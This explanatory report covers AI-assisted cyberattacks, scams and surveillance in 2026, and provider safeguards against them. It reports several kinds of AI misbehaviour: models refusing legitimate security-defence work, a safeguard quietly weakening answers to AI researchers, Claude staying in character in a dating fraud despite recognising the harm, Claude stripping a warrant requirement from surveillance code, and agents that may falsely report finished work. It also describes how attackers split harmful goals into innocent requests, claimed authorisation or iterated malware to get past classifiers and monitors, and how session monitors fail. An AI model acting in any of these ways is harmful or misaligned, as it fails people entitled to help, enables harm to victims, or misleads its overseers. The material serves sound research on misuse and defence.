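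Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data. Honest and criminal work differ most at this stage, because a security tester may estimate what a breach would cost the client but has little reason to ask how to sell the client's data. A provider could treat such a question as evidence about the whole session and have someone review the account. In this case the blocks stopped only individual requests, and the attacker eventually got a list of options that included extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly.

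One of the OALABS researchers, writing as Sergei, opposes making the models refuse more requests. He argues that professional testers describe their work in the same terms as this attacker did, and that even people may not be able to tell the two apart. Attackers could also switch to a less restrictive model, such as China's Kimi. The models in the logs, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were already at least a generation old. His argument is strong for the break-ins, which could have passed for real tests. It is much weaker for requests to monetise stolen data, because blocking those would inconvenience few honest testers.

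### Other exposed logs, and CyberCartel

The security group Cisco Talos has collected many logs left behind by other attackers, which it describes in *Keep going bro, you've got this*. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers of all skill levels in these logs mostly used closed models, which only the provider can run.

Some of these operations were large. An exposed server held records of more than 900 successful attacks by an operation called Bissa scanner, which used Claude Code to help harvest passwords. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* also gives 900 as the number of organisations compromised, though one organisation can be attacked successfully more than once. On 30 November 2026, SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* described another exposed server, from which an attacker had used two agents,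 Strix and Cairn, to breach three payment processors and steal 737,793 card records.

Established criminals have adopted agents too. CyberCartel has attacked Latin American businesses since at least 2012. In October 2026 the security startup Straiker reported in *CARLIY0S* that the group had built a system combining Claude, Grok and Kimi, models from three different companies. The evidence came from the group's own systems.

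Accounts of the damage differ. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, the group stole data from over 400 institutions. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* describes more than 400 targets, which is a weaker claim. The group does seem to have taken some data, since El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) reports that Straiker found a database of 4,493 records containing passwords and other login details. Several records could belong to one institution, so the number of institutions breached is still unclear.

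Straiker also connects CyberCartel to an alleged front called Hexagon Security Labs Mexico. Someone posing as a security company has a ready explanation for almost any hacking request.

Some criminals use AI without using agents. In July 2026 the security company Elastic described a fraud ring that targeted customers of Mexican banks. Tarre (2026) reports in *Elastic finds AI-assisted banking fraud ring in Mexico* that a language model appears to have helped write much of the ring's malicious software, which monitored victims' computers and pushed the victims into phone calls with the fraudsters. Elastic considered this an everyday use of AI, not an autonomous attack. The case is more like those OpenAI reported in 2024 and 2025 than like CyberCartel.

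### Spies, students and data thieves

Anthropic published its own misuse cases in September 2026, covering activity from December 2025 to August 2026. They range from a suspected Russian intelligence operation to the work of one person with a political grudge.

GTG-20006, the suspected Russian operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

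The group had agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software. If one did, the agents changed the software and tested it again until none did. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Defenders used to slow attackers down whenever they learned to recognise a tool, because somebody had to rebuild it by hand. Anthropic thinks that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", rebuild faster than defenders can respond, but it gives no measurements of how often this happened. The problem is worst for products that recognise a program by its appearance, because defenders can still watch for what the program has to do, such as stealing passwords or copying files.

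A second group, GTG-10007, worked in Chinese, probably from the city of Changsha, and targeted about 50 organisations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the group's search for software flaws to two undergraduates, but Anthropic describes a larger team that included two students. The team's agents searched around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Some of these may not be real, since GTG-1002's agent often invented findings, but the group did confirm several flaws in one major security product in its own lab.

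Much of what the group did would have been hard to distinguish from a legitimate career in security. Companies pay people to find flaws in lab copies of their products. One of the students had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another. The group differed from legitimate researchers in attacking other people's systems, but a provider that saw only the lab work would have had little reason to intervene.

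The third case involves several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One affiliate searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another breached a software company and, through it, took data from about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says agents did nearly all of the work. In a different break-in, the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

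One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, the attacker was both a legitimate researcher and a criminal, and a provider could not sort such a customer into one group or the other by checking a name or professional record.

Anthropic also describes GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and gained access to at least 14. The activist, who worked with stolen API keys, took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, some containing people's political opinions, and then built a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

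Anthropic concludes from such cases that an attack's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it. The evidence for this is strongest on volume of work, because one person can now process stolen data and attack victims in parallel at a rate that used to require a team. But the methods were mostly familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software, and the cases don't establish that a lone activist could stay hidden as long as an intelligence service.

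The amount of autonomy is also a poor guide to the damage. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and Anthropic says several of the most serious compromises came from operations where a person directed every step. A provider that looked only for unattended agents would therefore miss some of the worst cases. None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so their results reflect what somewhat weaker models allowed.

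### Scams, propaganda and surveillance

Deception can be harder to detect than hacking because a deceptive conversation may contain nothing unusual, while hacking involves commands that a monitor can recognise. Anthropic found that an app studio in China, GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. Messaging used up an allowance that customers paid to refill.

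The studio also hired real people to do what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls. Customers saw about three AI personas for every real person and could not tell which was which. Other companies' models produced pictures and suggested replies for the hired workers to send.

The standing instructions looked to Anthropic like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. They told the personas never to admit to being automated, but a game designer might write the same thing for a character whom players know to be fictional. The fraud depended on what the studio had told its customers, which never passed through the API. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who mentioned serious illness or acute distress, but still replied in character.

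OpenAI's old practice of reviewing each app before launch might not have prevented this, even though a reviewer could have read the advertising. The studio's apps contained a component that switched on only while Apple or Google was inspecting them, and the studio could hide its outside payment pages during that time. It would probably have shown a model provider an equally clean version.

Propaganda can need even less supervision. In a case labelled GTG-54006, one person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a small program that called the API to invent news in fixed batches, each with 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 picture descriptions. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. The stories supported the Awami League, a party then out of power, and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A second program queued the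 finished videos on YouTube.

Hardly anyone may have seen the campaign. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence of a wider audience. A French advertising agency published 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, but reached few more people. The operations that did reach many people worked through state broadcasters that already had an audience. OpenAI had found much the same in 2024. Anthropic can see a campaign being written but can't see how many people read it, so it depends on outside researchers for these estimates.

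In Mali, a single consultant used Claude as the main programmer of a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any chosen phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local computers with a local model, so the ban didn't affect it.

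A weapons group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work among sessions. It test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

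Bans are therefore much more effective against some offenders than others. The dating apps needed a model for every message, so losing access would have stopped the personas' messages until the studio found a replacement. Somebody who needs a model only to write software can keep using the software after a ban. The provider then has to catch the misuse during development, when each request looks most like ordinary programming.

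### The 832 banned accounts

Cases like these are striking because Anthropic and the security companies chose them for publication. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a wider group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking in the year to March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to match against the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, so they are not a random sample of those banned.

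Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed. The usual formula multiplies these parts, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. The researchers give the example of a beginner who accidentally gets a model to build a self-spreading attack program. Multiplication would give this case a zero because there was no malicious intent, but a provider would want to know about the program. The drawback of adding is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and an account that harmed nobody can outrank one that caused harm.

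The median account used the model for 16 techniques. Most people wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 accounts used the model to develop malicious software. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The researchers then checked which account features correlated with a high score.

| Feature of the account | Relation to the risk score |
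|---|---|
| Technical skill | Weak: correlation of 0.28 after removing skill from the score |
| Number of techniques | Weak: correlation of 0.27 |
| Use of chat, the API or a coding agent | No statistically detectable difference |
| Use of the model for lateral movement | 10.5 points higher on average |

A correlation of 0.28 means that skill accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. Counting techniques doesn't work well either. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because it had a program that let its agents carry out one stage after another.

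The result for lateral movement is less informative than it looks, because the researchers say lateral movement is one of the activities they weight most heavily in their scoring. Accounts that did it would tend to score higher whatever else they did. The researchers removed skill from the score before testing skill, but they describe no similar correction for techniques.

About 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, and people who used only the chat page, the API or coding agents had similar risk scores. A provider therefore can't safely reserve its closest monitoring for one product. Agents may still add to the risk. Every account in the study had already done enough to earn a ban, and a skilled person can type a chatbot's suggestions into a terminal by hand. The comparison groups were also fairly small because so many accounts used Claude Code, so the study could have missed a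 moderate difference.

Anthropic could see whole sessions in Claude Code, so it would naturally have found more abuse there and described it in more detail. Since the researchers selected accounts by how much detail they had, misuse through private wrappers is probably underrepresented. The sample therefore doesn't show that 80 percent of all malicious users prefer Claude Code.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second, the study's most widely quoted result. Guru and colleagues believe people are using models for more dangerous work, but they admit better detection may have contributed to the rise.

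A plausible improvement in detection could explain the whole increase. There were about 0.50 higher-risk accounts for each low-risk one in the first half, and about 1.28 in the second. If the offenders hadn't changed but Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones, the published figures would be the same. Anthropic did add detection methods during that year, especially after the extortion and espionage cases of 2025, but nobody outside the company knows how much difference they made.

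Some details suggest that the change is real. In the second half, the use of models to look up accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft rose by 6.2 percent, while the development of attack tools fell by 12 percent. A move from preparation to live attacks would produce this pattern, but so would better detection of live attacks. The models also improved during the year, and since the score includes the model's contribution, it could rise even if the same people kept making the same requests. In that case the danger would have increased, but not because the offenders had become more ambitious.

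### Undetected cases and missing comparisons

Investigators learned of nearly all these cases because the provider noticed the activity or the attacker carelessly exposed the evidence. Attackers who avoid the provider's detectors and protect their own servers won't be found in either way. The published cases therefore probably make attackers look clumsier than they are, and nobody can estimate total misuse by counting them.

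These cases are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because a provider that investigated less and published nothing would look safer. Claude appears in most of them, but Anthropic publishes unusually detailed reports about its own customers, and Claude Code leaves detailed logs that outsiders can find.

The great advantage of the exposed logs is that the provider's detectors didn't select them. If outsiders recovered the logs of 20 attackers and the provider had already flagged five of them, that would suggest it misses about three quarters of careless attackers, and presumably a larger share of careful ones. Providers could publish this comparison without revealing how their detectors work. It would be a much better measure of their safeguards than the number of accounts they ban, which rises both when detection improves and when misuse increases.

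Uplift is harder to measure. Anthropic defines it as how much more harm somebody caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The logs cover only what happened with AI, so the harm the person would have caused without it has to be estimated.

Of the cases, the OALABS logs are probably the strongest evidence of large uplift, because the attacker's vague prompts show how little he contributed. Without the agent, though, he might still have breached a few of the same companies with ready-made attack tools. Experienced groups can be compared with their own past. CyberCartel had been attacking businesses for more than a decade before it used agents, and Straiker says it now attacks more of them, faster than human hackers could. But the group's membership, targets and other tools may also have changed over those years. ShinyHunters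 was already known for very large thefts, so the size of its affiliates' thefts in 2026 isn't enough to determine what the agents added.

An attacker who loses access to one model can try the next best, and CyberCartel already used models from three companies. The harm a provider can prevent by blocking an attacker is therefore the difference between what its model allows and what the attacker's alternative allows, plus any harm avoided through the delay of switching, rather than the difference from a world without AI. That difference may be large for a beginner who depends on the strongest model for everything they can't do themselves, and quite small for a group that has built its system to work with several models.

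Researchers could measure part of this by randomly assigning beginners to attack practice networks with a leading model, a weaker free one or no model. The experiment would show how much each model improves the chance of a successful break-in, but not how many people attempt a real one only because an agent has made it easy.

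## Automatic blocking and its cost to legitimate users, 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began applying much stricter automatic checks to security work done with their strongest models. Before then, someone who passed off a break-in as an authorised test often got help, and investigators found the account only later. The new checks act during the conversation. They also block authorised users, as both companies expected.

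### What each safeguard acts on

Developers train models to refuse clearly malicious requests, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* gives stealing login details as an example. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, separate classifiers on Claude Fable 5 check every request and everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

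An agent wrapper receives nearly the same signal from a refusal as from a classifier block. Anthropic's API gives both the same stop reason and identifies the classifier responsible for a block in a separate field.

Providers need monitors because a single request often reveals little about how dangerous an account is. Guru and colleagues found that 84.4 percent of the 832 banned accounts they studied had used the model to help avoid detection, but the riskiest and least risky accounts did so at about the same rate. A classifier that recognises this technique can stop the request without helping investigators decide which accounts to look at first. Anthropic is therefore developing signals that span many steps, such as an agent carrying out successive stages of an attack without human direction.

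An account ban ends all of a customer's work, legitimate or not. Providers can tolerate more errors when blocking requests than when banning accounts, because a mistaken block may delay a programmer by a few minutes, while a mistaken ban can close a business. This is much of the appeal of rerouting, in which a weaker model answers the suspicious request.

### Rerouting to a weaker model

OpenAI introduced rerouting in Codex in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its internal safety rules. Automatic monitors looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2.

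Many of these checks initially applied to whole accounts, though OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Developers whose accounts were wrongly flagged could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity, even if their work had nothing to do with security. When OpenAI published its guidance, only an alpha version of the Codex command-line program notified users when they were switched to a weaker model, and other versions were to follow within days. Until then, developers could find the change in the API logs but might otherwise have noticed only worse answers. OpenAI expected the measure to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and gave no error rate.

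Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a broader version on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Anthropic gives Mythos only to vetted organisations and puts extra classifiers on Fable. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's output to train a competitor), Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable.

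In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and the conversation stays on Opus. A user who switches back may trigger the same block again, because the original request is still in the conversation. On the API, the model doesn't switch unless the customer has set up a fallback. Without one, the wrapper receives a refusal, and an unattended agent may stop if its developer hadn't planned for this.

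Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that it blocks before any answer appears, but it does charge for blocked requests about biology, distillation and AI development, to discourage people from probing the safeguards. It says false positives are rarest in those three categories, which implies that cybersecurity blocks are wrong more often, although it doesn't publish the rates.

At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards deliberately weakened the model's answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Although this share was small, AI researchers could not know whether a poor answer was deliberate. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that within two days Anthropic had promised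 to make the restriction visible, and that it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Honest users need to know when they are blocked so that they can appeal or choose another tool, even though this also gives malicious users some information about the safeguard.

### Prohibited and dual-use activity

After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

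| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, taking stolen data out of a victim's network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits, moving through a network | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
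| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use activities are also dangerous, but security professionals do them every day.

The distinction between prohibited and dual-use activity made no difference to ordinary customers on Fable 5, because Anthropic blocked both. It matters more on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the company blocks both by default there too, but vetted defenders can apply to have only the dual-use block lifted.

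Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as bypassing security software to test whether it works. It classes the study of malware as benign, but its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October, warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

Deciding when to block searches for software flaws was even harder. Anthropic originally meant to block Fable 5 only from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. That rule makes sense, because blocking what an attacker can get elsewhere protects nobody. But it requires a classifier to estimate how hard a flaw would be for other companies' models to find, and that changes whenever one of those companies releases a better model. In September Anthropic adopted a simpler rule for Fable 5.1. Anyone may use it to look for flaws in source code, but requests to write exploits,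 run penetration tests or scan compiled programs still go to Opus.

Anthropic also makes its classifiers stricter than these categories require. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it believes they are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier should then reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

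Anthropic soon tightened the safeguards further. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration.

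Anthropic described what Fable 5 had done as routine defensive work, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often than before. Access returned on 1 July. Most customers probably preferred a stricter Fable 5 to none, but by Anthropic's account, attackers could use weaker models to get anything the new classifier blocks.

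### False alarms when misuse is rare

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the legitimate ones. It flags 95 harmful sessions and 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

This would be a good detector by most standards. It produces so many false alarms because legitimate sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. Only the false-positive rate changes in the table.

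| False-positive rate | Harmful sessions flagged | Legitimate sessions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, banning every flagged account would drive away thousands of honest customers to remove at most 95 offenders. Sending the flagged sessions to a weaker model would do much less damage. The provider could also run a slower, more careful check on only those sessions. If that check kept 90 percent of the harmful sessions and 5 percent of the legitimate ones, about 86 harmful and 500 legitimate sessions would remain, few enough for people to review. The gain would be smaller if both checks reacted to the same features, because the careful check would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

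An agent session is more likely than a chat to include a wrong block because agents send so many requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks one in 10,000 legitimate requests and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong block in a session of 200 requests is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>200</sup>, or about 2 percent. In a chat of five messages, it is about 0.05 percent.

In practice, the classifier's errors aren't independent. A wrapper resends the conversation with every request, so a file that triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again. For the same average error rate, fewer sessions are blocked than if errors were independent, but those that are may be blocked repeatedly. Some people will then find a model nearly unusable, while most never see a block.

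### Complaints and the providers' figures

SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports more than 30 complaints from Claude Code users on GitHub in April 2026, up sharply from October 2025. The safeguards had blocked prompts in Russian, teaching material for a cybersecurity course and work on the structure of biological molecules. In another case, the API failed to recognise an exemption that Anthropic had already granted, an error unrelated to the classifier's accuracy.

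Thirty reports can't establish an error rate, because most people who are blocked never report it publicly, and outsiders can't check whether those who do were doing harmless work. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, one of the more detailed accounts, describes a block in Claude Code and an application to Anthropic, which approved the user for dual-use security work a few days later. In that case, Anthropic itself accepted that the user had a legitimate purpose.

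After Fable 5 launched, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a session in which he had typed only "hello!" The cause may be stored memory about disease research, which the classifiers also read, but nobody has confirmed this.

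Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure counts every fallback, including those that stopped real misuse, so the false positive rate must be lower. If each session had 200 independent requests, triggering in 5 percent of sessions would mean blocking about one request in 4,000.

But an average is a poor measure of the effect on the people most affected. If 5 percent of sessions belonged to biologists and security workers, and 80 percent of those sessions triggered a fallback, the overall rate would be 4 percent even if no other session did. Anthropic hasn't published rates by profession. It did say in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would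 have delayed the release by weeks or months.

That choice also makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. When Fable 5 blocked a vaccine researcher, the classifier was working as Anthropic intended, so by the company's definition this was not an error, even though the researcher lost access to the model for legitimate work. Anthropic's false positive figures can therefore fall without such researchers being any better off.

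In August an update reduced how often biology requests fell back to Opus by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gave the 85 percent figure for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Requests involving professional research in virology, toxicology and drug design still went to Opus.

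The September announcement also reported an improvement in the cybersecurity safeguards, which it described in one place as 60 percent fewer false positives and in another as about 60 percent fewer interventions per Claude Code session, a different measure. Part of the drop came from allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws, which the earlier safeguards had blocked on purpose. Customers benefit either way, but that part of the drop isn't evidence that the classifier has become better at telling honest users from criminals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

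Test scores roughly indicate how much the safeguards reduce capability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Since they are the same model, the safeguards probably account for most of the gap and chance for some of it.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the original Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself on Agents' Last Exam, another test of agents. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 and 22.0 percent overall. If the overall score is a simple average over all the tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15 percent of them, compared with 5 percent of ordinary sessions. Hard technical work seems to trigger the safeguards more often than typical use does. The diversions lowered the overall score only slightly because Opus 4.8 was a fairly strong replacement.

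In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests among different models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla's business benefits when customers use several providers, but Anthropic evidently took such complaints seriously, since it presented the looser safeguards as a response to customer feedback.

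### Refusals to cyber defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of legitimate security users, covers the models' own answers, not the newer classifiers. It uses 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender at an authorised event, so any refusal was a mistake.

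The models failed to help in 291 cases, or 12.2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 19.5 percent of its exchanges, GPT-4o in 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3, a downloadable model from Meta, in 6.6 percent. The rate varied widely by task, from 43.8 percent for changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack, to 34.3 percent for analysing malware and 18.9 percent for responding to a break-in. No model refused to analyse logs.

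Words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", raised the refusal rate from 11.2 to 30.5 percent. Models also refused 21.8 percent of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers rewrote the refused kind of request without that statement but kept the task the same, the rate fell to 13.7 percent, which suggests the difference wasn't just due to students mentioning their authorisation mainly when asking for riskier things. The models had apparently learned to treat a claim of authorisation as a sign of an attack, perhaps because so many attackers make one.

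The models refused 50 percent of requests that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation. This is the study's most striking figure but also its weakest, because it rests on too few requests to support a precise rate. Based on the published percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack-related word, and about ten of those also claimed authorisation.

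Campbell and colleagues also defined refusal broadly, counting answers that recommended consulting a professional and generic advice that left out practical details. A program detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, a method that Gringras had found could create or reverse results in a different study. Campbell and colleagues had people validate the method, but some of their 291 refusals may have been merely unhelpful answers.

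The refusals were easier to predict from a request's overall meaning than from its keywords. The researchers trained one program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each request's meaning, and another from the presence of attack-related words and claims of authorisation. They measured each program by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random refused request above a random answered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first program scored 0.827 and the second 0.572. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones overall, rather than simply reacting to forbidden words, but this still hinders people whose job is to study attacks.

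All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the model rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics. It also says that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify "somewhat more readily" than Opus 5 does. This makes the model easier for honest testers to use, but the criminals of 2025 and 2026 made the same kind of claim. As long as the claim is only text in a request, a provider that changes how readily the model accepts it will help or hinder both groups together.

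Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for agents. A student can rephrase a question, but an unattended agent responding to a break-in might fail partway through and report that it had finished. Rerouting reduces this risk if the developer has set it up, because the agent at least gets an answer. The study didn't test agents, so it is unknown how often they fail this way.

### Monitors that read the whole session

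Monitors can avoid some of these errors by waiting for more evidence. In October 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi) tested how well monitors do this and whether they raise the alarm at the right moment.

The benchmark contains about 6,200 agent transcripts. In some, a user divides a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, as GTG-1002 did. The researchers took 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests from an earlier collection. They had Gemma 4, a downloadable Google model, play the agent and invent the results of its tool calls. In another 582 transcripts, they mixed harmless requests in among the harmful ones. A further 2,828 involve prompt injection. The remaining 1,644 are copies of harmful transcripts, except that the agent declines to continue.

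The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Most gave each message a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 10 percent of the harmless transcripts. In each harmful transcript, they also marked the period from when the agent first committed to something harmful until it carried out the user's goal. In their example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 would be too late.

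The table gives results on the divided requests for four monitors, all using Gemma 4. Each column uses the threshold that gives its best results.

| What the monitor judged | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag within the marked period |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the conversation so far | 94% | 43% |
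| Passages that another step had picked out of the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Letting the monitor read the conversation so far raised the share of harmful transcripts it caught from 78 percent to well over 90 percent. A monitor that judged the agent's actions detected prompt injection with an AUC of 0.985, while one that judged the purpose of the conversation scored 0.52, barely better than chance.

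Most badly timed flags came too early. This may be a smaller failure than the scores suggest, since an early flag still comes before the harm. The researchers examined 21 of these flags and found only one with nothing harmful earlier in the transcript, although preparation that did no direct damage triggered many of them. A provider that wanted to stop the session would often welcome the early warning, but one that had to justify the interruption to a customer might prefer to wait for stronger evidence.

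The monitors also flagged people whom the model was about to turn away. In one set of transcripts, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have first committed to something harmful. With most of the monitor models, the configurations that judged actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these transcripts. The monitor that judged purpose usually gave the refusal message 8.0 to 9.3 points out of 10, even though the refusal meant the harm wouldn't happen.

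Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent never acted. This is right if the monitor is meant to stop dangerous actions, since interrupting a refusal achieves nothing. If it is meant to find malicious customers, a harmful request is evidence whether or not the model complied. The users in these transcripts had all started on a harmful goal, but in real traffic some refusals are mistakes, as the competition students learned. If a monitor treated a refusal as a sign of guilt, users who were wrongly refused would also be investigated.

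These results probably overstate how well the monitors perform. A provider must choose its threshold before seeing the traffic. When the researchers chose thresholds using separate transcripts, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average. One model wrote all the agents' messages, and other models marked where the harm began. When two models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message 67.5 percent of the time.

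A 10 percent false positive rate is also far too high for a provider. In the invented example above, the provider would flag 99,990 legitimate sessions to catch about 95 harmful ones. Pramod and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

### Do broader refusals hurt defenders more than attackers?

Campbell and colleagues argue that a model that refuses security requests turns away defenders along with attackers, because both need help with similar tasks. The attacker can then switch to a model with fewer restrictions, while the defender may have to stick to tools an employer has approved. During a break-in, even a short delay can do harm. Help Net Security reports that OALABS researchers reached the same conclusion after studying a beginner's intrusions.

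Attackers' and defenders' tasks overlap only in part, as the beginner's questions about selling stolen data showed. Broad refusals hinder defenders most on shared tasks, such as studying malware, scanning for flaws and testing passwords.

Attackers can also switch models, and CyberCartel used three companies' models at once. But switching must have drawbacks for many attackers. The hackers in Cisco Talos's logs mostly used closed models, despite the risk of blocks and bans. They would have had little reason to keep using them if a less restricted model had worked equally well.

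Defenders can change models too. A security team can download Llama, the least restrictive model in the competition study, for free and run it on its own computers. A freelance tester could switch in an afternoon, though a large company may take months to approve a new model. Vetted professionals can also apply for looser safeguards. The argument is strongest for people who need help urgently and have neither an approved alternative nor verified access.

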